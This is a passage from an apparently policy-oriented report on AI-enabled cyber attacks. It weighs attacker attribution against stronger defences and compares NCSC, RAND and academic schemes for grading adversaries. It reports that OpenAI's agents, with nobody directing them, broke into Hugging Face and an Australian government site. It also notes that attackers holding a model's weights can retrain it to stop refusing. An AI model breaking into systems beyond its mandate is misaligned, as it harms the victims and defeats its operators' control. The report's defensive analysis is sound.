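The offence would not require proof that anyone intended the break-in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, did not want companies to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". But OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the June incident, and Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the proposed laws would have covered it. The government has not published the review's findings. It plans to bring its AI bill to parliament in 2027.

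Such a law works best against a company with staff, customers and assets, and would be much less effective against an unsupervised agent that someone abroad runs on a downloaded model.

### Whether to spend on defences or on finding the attacker

These cases support two different conclusions. Governments may need to work harder to identify attackers, because they can no longer tell who an attacker is from its abilities. Or they may do better to strengthen their defences and care less about who is attacking.

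The case for denial is strong for ordinary networks. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt its damaged machines and replaced its passwords before it knew whose agents had broken in. Cyber Daily reported that the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, urged organisations to disconnect systems that do not need to be exposed, patch faster, replace old technology, control access and rehearse their response. None of these steps requires knowing who the attacker is.

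In *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*, the Australian Signals Directorate goes further and advises large organisations to make one named executive responsible for both the hostile risk from attackers who use AI and the accidental risk from the organisation's own AI. It also asks boards to accept that public services will sometimes go offline briefly for urgent repairs. These interruptions are a real drawback of denial, and a hospital may find them harder to bear than a shop.

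Defenders also need good tools for denial to work. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the safeguards blocked requests containing real attack code because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in-house. Open-weight models can make attackers harder to identify, but in this case one helped the defenders.

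Even with better defences, governments must decide how to respond to an attacker who gets through. Suppose that an AI agent disabled a port's computers during a crisis over Taiwan. The operator could restore them without knowing who was responsible, but the American president would need to know before deciding whether to retaliate against China, arrest a gang or contact a company in California. The wrong choice could start a war, and the attacker's tools would be weaker evidence of its identity than they would have been ten years ago. Attribution also takes time. The United States took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry, and Hugging Face learned who had attacked it within days only because OpenAI admitted responsibility.

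Both conclusions are therefore right, but about different decisions. For most hospitals, ports and government websites, denial should come first, since operators have to fix the same weaknesses anyway and most attackers will never be punished. Threatening states with punishment is still worthwhile, because their leaders have something to lose and intelligence services can sometimes discover their plans. Governments should make that threat mainly for the gravest attacks, and avoid promising to retaliate faster than they can identify the attacker. They should also spend more on informers, intercepted messages and financial records than on studying malware, because those sources change least when attackers share a model.

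Reporting rules are a simple way to learn who was responsible when a company's own agent has done the damage. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August. If the law had required a report within three days, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days before the email arrived. A hostile user of a downloaded model would have no reason to report anything. If nobody had admitted responsibility, Australian officials would have had very little evidence for deciding whether a foreign spy, a criminal or somebody's runaway software was responsible.

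## Sorting adversaries by skill and resources

A hospital that cannot identify its attackers can still prepare for attackers with a given level of skill and money. Several organisations already sort adversaries by skill and resources, mostly ignoring nationality. Capabilities-based planners had trouble deciding how much defence was enough. A graded scale can help because a defender can aim to stop everyone up to a certain grade and accept some risk from anyone above it.

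### The NCSC's three columns

In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which forecast how much AI would help different attackers over the next two years. Its table groups attackers into three columns, ordered by skill and resources. The first covers only highly capable states. The second covers other capable states, organised criminal gangs and companies that sell hacking services to governments. The third covers less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists, who hack for a political cause.

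The NCSC graded the expected help, from lowest to highest, as "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" or "significant uplift". The table below numbers these grades 1 to 4 and uses 0 for no help.

| Stage of an attack | Highly capable states | Capable states, organised crime, companies selling to states | Less-skilled criminals and hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | 2 | 2 | 3 |
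| Tricking people, stealing passwords | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Writing malware and attack code | Possibly 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Moving through the network | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copying data out | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The weakest attackers gain most in the first two rows, but the NCSC noted that they started from a low base. A criminal who improves a great deal can still be far less capable than an intelligence service. The NCSC thought only the strongest states might own enough malware to train a model to write more, and called this a "realistic possibility" (a 40 to 50 per cent chance on the British government's scale). It also warned that data, money and expertise might matter less as better models spread.

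The forecast in the fourth row has proved the least accurate. The NCSC expected AI to give novices no help in moving through a network. Two years later, AI was helping the low-skilled hacker Amazon investigated do exactly that, and open-weight models got through much of AISI's simulated network.

The NCSC extended the forecast in May 2025, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, and dropped the table. It still expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. It expected most other groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models, and thought the release of capable open-source models probably made it easier to build hacking tools. It also began sorting the victims, predicting a "digital divide" between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large proportion that did not. It considered fully automated advanced attacks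 unlikely by 2027, but fourteen months later OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies kept the same ranking. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), they expected the most advanced operations to remain with states that could adapt models or build their own.

Late that year, the NCSC extended its projections to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, and it named countries in its annual review of 3 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *NCSC annual review* that the agency thought it "highly likely" (80 to 90 per cent) that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. The agency thought a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure using AI-powered malware was equally likely by then, but did not link that forecast to any country.

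### RAND's five tiers

RAND made finer distinctions in 2024, when it studied how AI companies could protect their models' weights from thieves. James Q. Zhang lists its five tiers in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, which he wrote as a master's student at Tsinghua University in Beijing:

1. amateur attempts
2. professional opportunistic efforts
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
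4. standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions
5. top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable institutions

RAND described each tier by its headcount, knowledge, equipment, budget and time. In the second tier, one person skilled in information security spends a few weeks and up to $10,000, using personal equipment. In the fifth, about 1,000 people work for years with up to $1 billion.

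RAND graded operations rather than attackers. An intelligence service with a routine interest in a company runs a tier-four operation, but the same service runs a tier-five operation if its government badly wants what the company has. A company choosing between those two levels of protection therefore has to judge a particular government's motives, which is mostly unnecessary at the lower tiers.

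### The attackers AI companies have in mind

AI companies have to consider who might misuse a model before they release it, especially if they publish the weights. Many have adopted safety policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of danger. In April 2026, James Zhang found twelve developers with such policies and collected every description in them of an attacker who might use a model for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

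The start-up Magic gave the most precise description, a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Microsoft explained that a "medium-skilled" person might have a scientific or technical education. Google DeepMind worried about "well-resourced state actors" in cyber operations, and Meta about "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" in the weapons category. The survey found that companies often used such terms without saying how much money or skill they meant. Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI described no attackers. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two of the main open-weight developers, were not among the twelve companies.

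Vague descriptions of adversaries make test results hard to interpret. If a model produces a working attack in 5 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can make five attempts has a 23 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵). An attacker who can make 100 attempts has a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). A company cannot say how dangerous the model is until it decides how many attempts its imagined attacker can make.

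Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons depend partly on whom the model would help. The lower one covers known types of weapon and people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one covers novel weapons and attackers such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

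Anthropic had already found such judgements difficult. In February, after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that it might soon become difficult or impossible to rule out that a model had reached the next threshold. The difficulty is partly scientific and partly a matter of wording, because one evaluator might take "moderately resourced" to mean $100,000 and another $10 million.

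### Six attributes

James Zhang proposed describing every imagined attacker by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. "Technical sophistication" here means skill with AI models. "Domain knowledge" means the expertise the attacker has without AI in the field of the attack, such as virology or hacking.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Part-way up | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Uses an existing chatbot | Builds software around models | Achieves what experts thought impossible |
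| Domain knowledge | None | Some expertise; can plan an approach | Mastery; invents new methods |
| Organisation | One to four people | 12 to 30 people with defined roles | 100 or more, with knowledge that outlasts individual members |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available tools | Restricted access, such as a university laboratory | Large permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | Over $10 million |
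| Time | Under a day | A week to a month | Over six months |

The money tiers are based on what attackers have actually spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 prices, and Aum Shinrikyo's nerve agent programme cost about $69 million. The evidence for the time tiers is weaker. Only 272 of the 1,360 American terrorism cases in one dataset included usable dates, and those dates measure planning time before an attack. The cyber figures measure how long intruders stayed in a network before somebody noticed them. The median was 14 days in 2025.

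Zhang used the scheme to argue that companies should match their tests to the attacker. His first example is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone with little money but knows microbiology and can use a university laboratory. Companies can learn little about such a person from the trials with novices, because the researcher mostly needs help with planning and logistics. Zhang therefore suggested testing a model on those tasks with trained biologists. His second example is a gang of five criminals who have money and AI skills but know little about their targets. For them, he would test whether a model supplies the missing knowledge. A company that rated both attackers "moderately capable" might run the wrong test for one of them.

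Written definitions still leave room for error. Zhang put the researcher in the second tier for AI skill, which requires running one's own model, but described someone with little experience beyond consumer chatbots. He put the gang in the third tier for infrastructure, which requires having its own facilities, but described a gang that rents them. If Zhang can misapply his own definitions, two agencies could easily grade the same gang differently.

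### Scoring three adversaries

Planners can adapt the six attributes to estimate the effect of a downloadable model. The scores below are illustrative guesses. The major state resembles China, the sanctioned state's cyber unit resembles North Korea's hackers, and the criminal group has five members who want money within a week.

The first number in each cell assumes the attacker can use only closed models with their safeguards on. The second is the tier the attacker could reach with a good open-weight model from late 2026. This departs from Zhang's definition of domain knowledge, which excludes whatever AI supplies and so would be the same in both cases.

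| Attribute | Major state's programme | Sanctioned state's cyber unit | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (1–5) | 5 → 5 | 3 → 4 | 1 → 3 |
| Domain knowledge (1–5) | 5 → 5 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 3 |
| Organisation (1–5) | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 3 |
| Infrastructure (1–4) | 4 → 4 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 1 |
| Money (1–5) | 5 → 5 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 2 |
| Time (1–5) | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 |

The cyber unit's hackers are already skilled, so its entry changes in only one row: with the weights, they can retrain a model to stop refusing requests. The gang's entries change in three rows. It can download a program like ARTEX to get a system of AI agents it could not have built, and it can use the model to understand an unfamiliar network.

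The gang's higher score for organisation is the most doubtful. Copies of a model can divide work among themselves, as they did for the rocket builders in northern Yemen, but they cannot stop a gang member from talking to the police. A stricter grader would leave its organisation score at 2.

After the download, the gang is one tier behind the cyber unit in both AI skill and domain knowledge, down from two. It is still two tiers behind in infrastructure and money and three behind in time, resources that a long campaign uses up.

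The table probably understates the change in two ways. First, the gang can now do more with the same money and time. AISI paid about $42 for a successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro against a simulated network, so $10,000 would cover about 240 runs. Zhang adjusted past attack costs for general inflation, but the price of hacking labour has fallen. Second, the top tiers have no upper limit, so the major state's score stays the same even if it runs ten thousand more copies of a model and pulls further ahead.

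### What the scores miss

Sorting by skill and resources separates adversaries that the older labels group together. The Houthis and a lone extortionist are both non-state actors, but the Houthis would reach the top tier for organisation and time, while the extortionist might be near the bottom for both. The NCSC's middle column, by contrast, groups states and gangs with similar abilities, which suits a port operator that has to stop both.

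None of the six attributes measures how many victims an attacker can reach. Yet the NCSC thought AI mainly increased attackers' speed, scale and persistence, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. It attributed the lower cost largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. It did not think the software gave a typical attacker any new ability. If the NCSC is right, the gang's scores for skill and knowledge should rise less than the table suggests, but the gang could still reach far more victims.

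The scheme also does not measure how well an organisation is run. Aum Shinrikyo had enough money for Zhang's highest tier and far more than 100 members, but it achieved much less than a planner would expect from those scores. Attackers with very low scores can also do serious harm. Zhang's example for the lowest money tier is the 2010 stabbing of the British politician Stephen Timms, who survived. Zhang estimates the attack cost at most $75.

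Intent is the largest gap in these classifications. The NCSC's 2024 table had a row for it, but the first two columns were marked "high" and the third "opportunistic", so a spy agency and a ransomware gang received the same rating. Zhang left intent out because he wanted to measure capacity. His six attributes would rank OpenAI alongside the major state's programme. OpenAI's agents did break into an Australian government website, but the Australian government had no reason to plan against the company as it would against a hostile state.

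British infrastructure operators have good reason to care about intent. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in June 2026 that three-quarters of cyber attacks on critical infrastructure over the previous year could be traced to hostile states. A water company that knew only how skilled its likely attackers were would not know that most of them worked for governments, or that, as Horne warned, its unrepaired weaknesses would be targets in a war.

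Information about adversaries' intent may also stay accurate longer than information about their skill. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged that AI was unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to make the actors faster and more efficient.

### Regrading

Skill tiers go out of date quickly because AI now supplies some of the skills they measure. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3 per cent of them had used AI to make attack tools such as malware.

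*An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, by the British IT company fromIT, reports that by the NCSC's reckoning, a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date by December 2026. This is because models are improving quickly. If the length of hacking task they can complete doubles every 5.7 months, as Lyptus Research found, it grows about 18-fold in the two years covered by the NCSC's 2024 table.

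A planner could avoid rescoring adversaries from scratch each time by keeping two sets of scores. The first would record what an adversary has without AI, including its people, money and patience, and would change only when intelligence about the adversary changed. The second would record what the adversary could do with the best open-weight model, and the planner would update it after each important release.

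Regrading means that defenders have to keep revising the level of security they aim for. A port might decide to stop every attacker up to RAND's second tier. If a new open-weight model then lets a second-tier criminal work like a syndicate, the port needs third-tier defences to keep out the same person.
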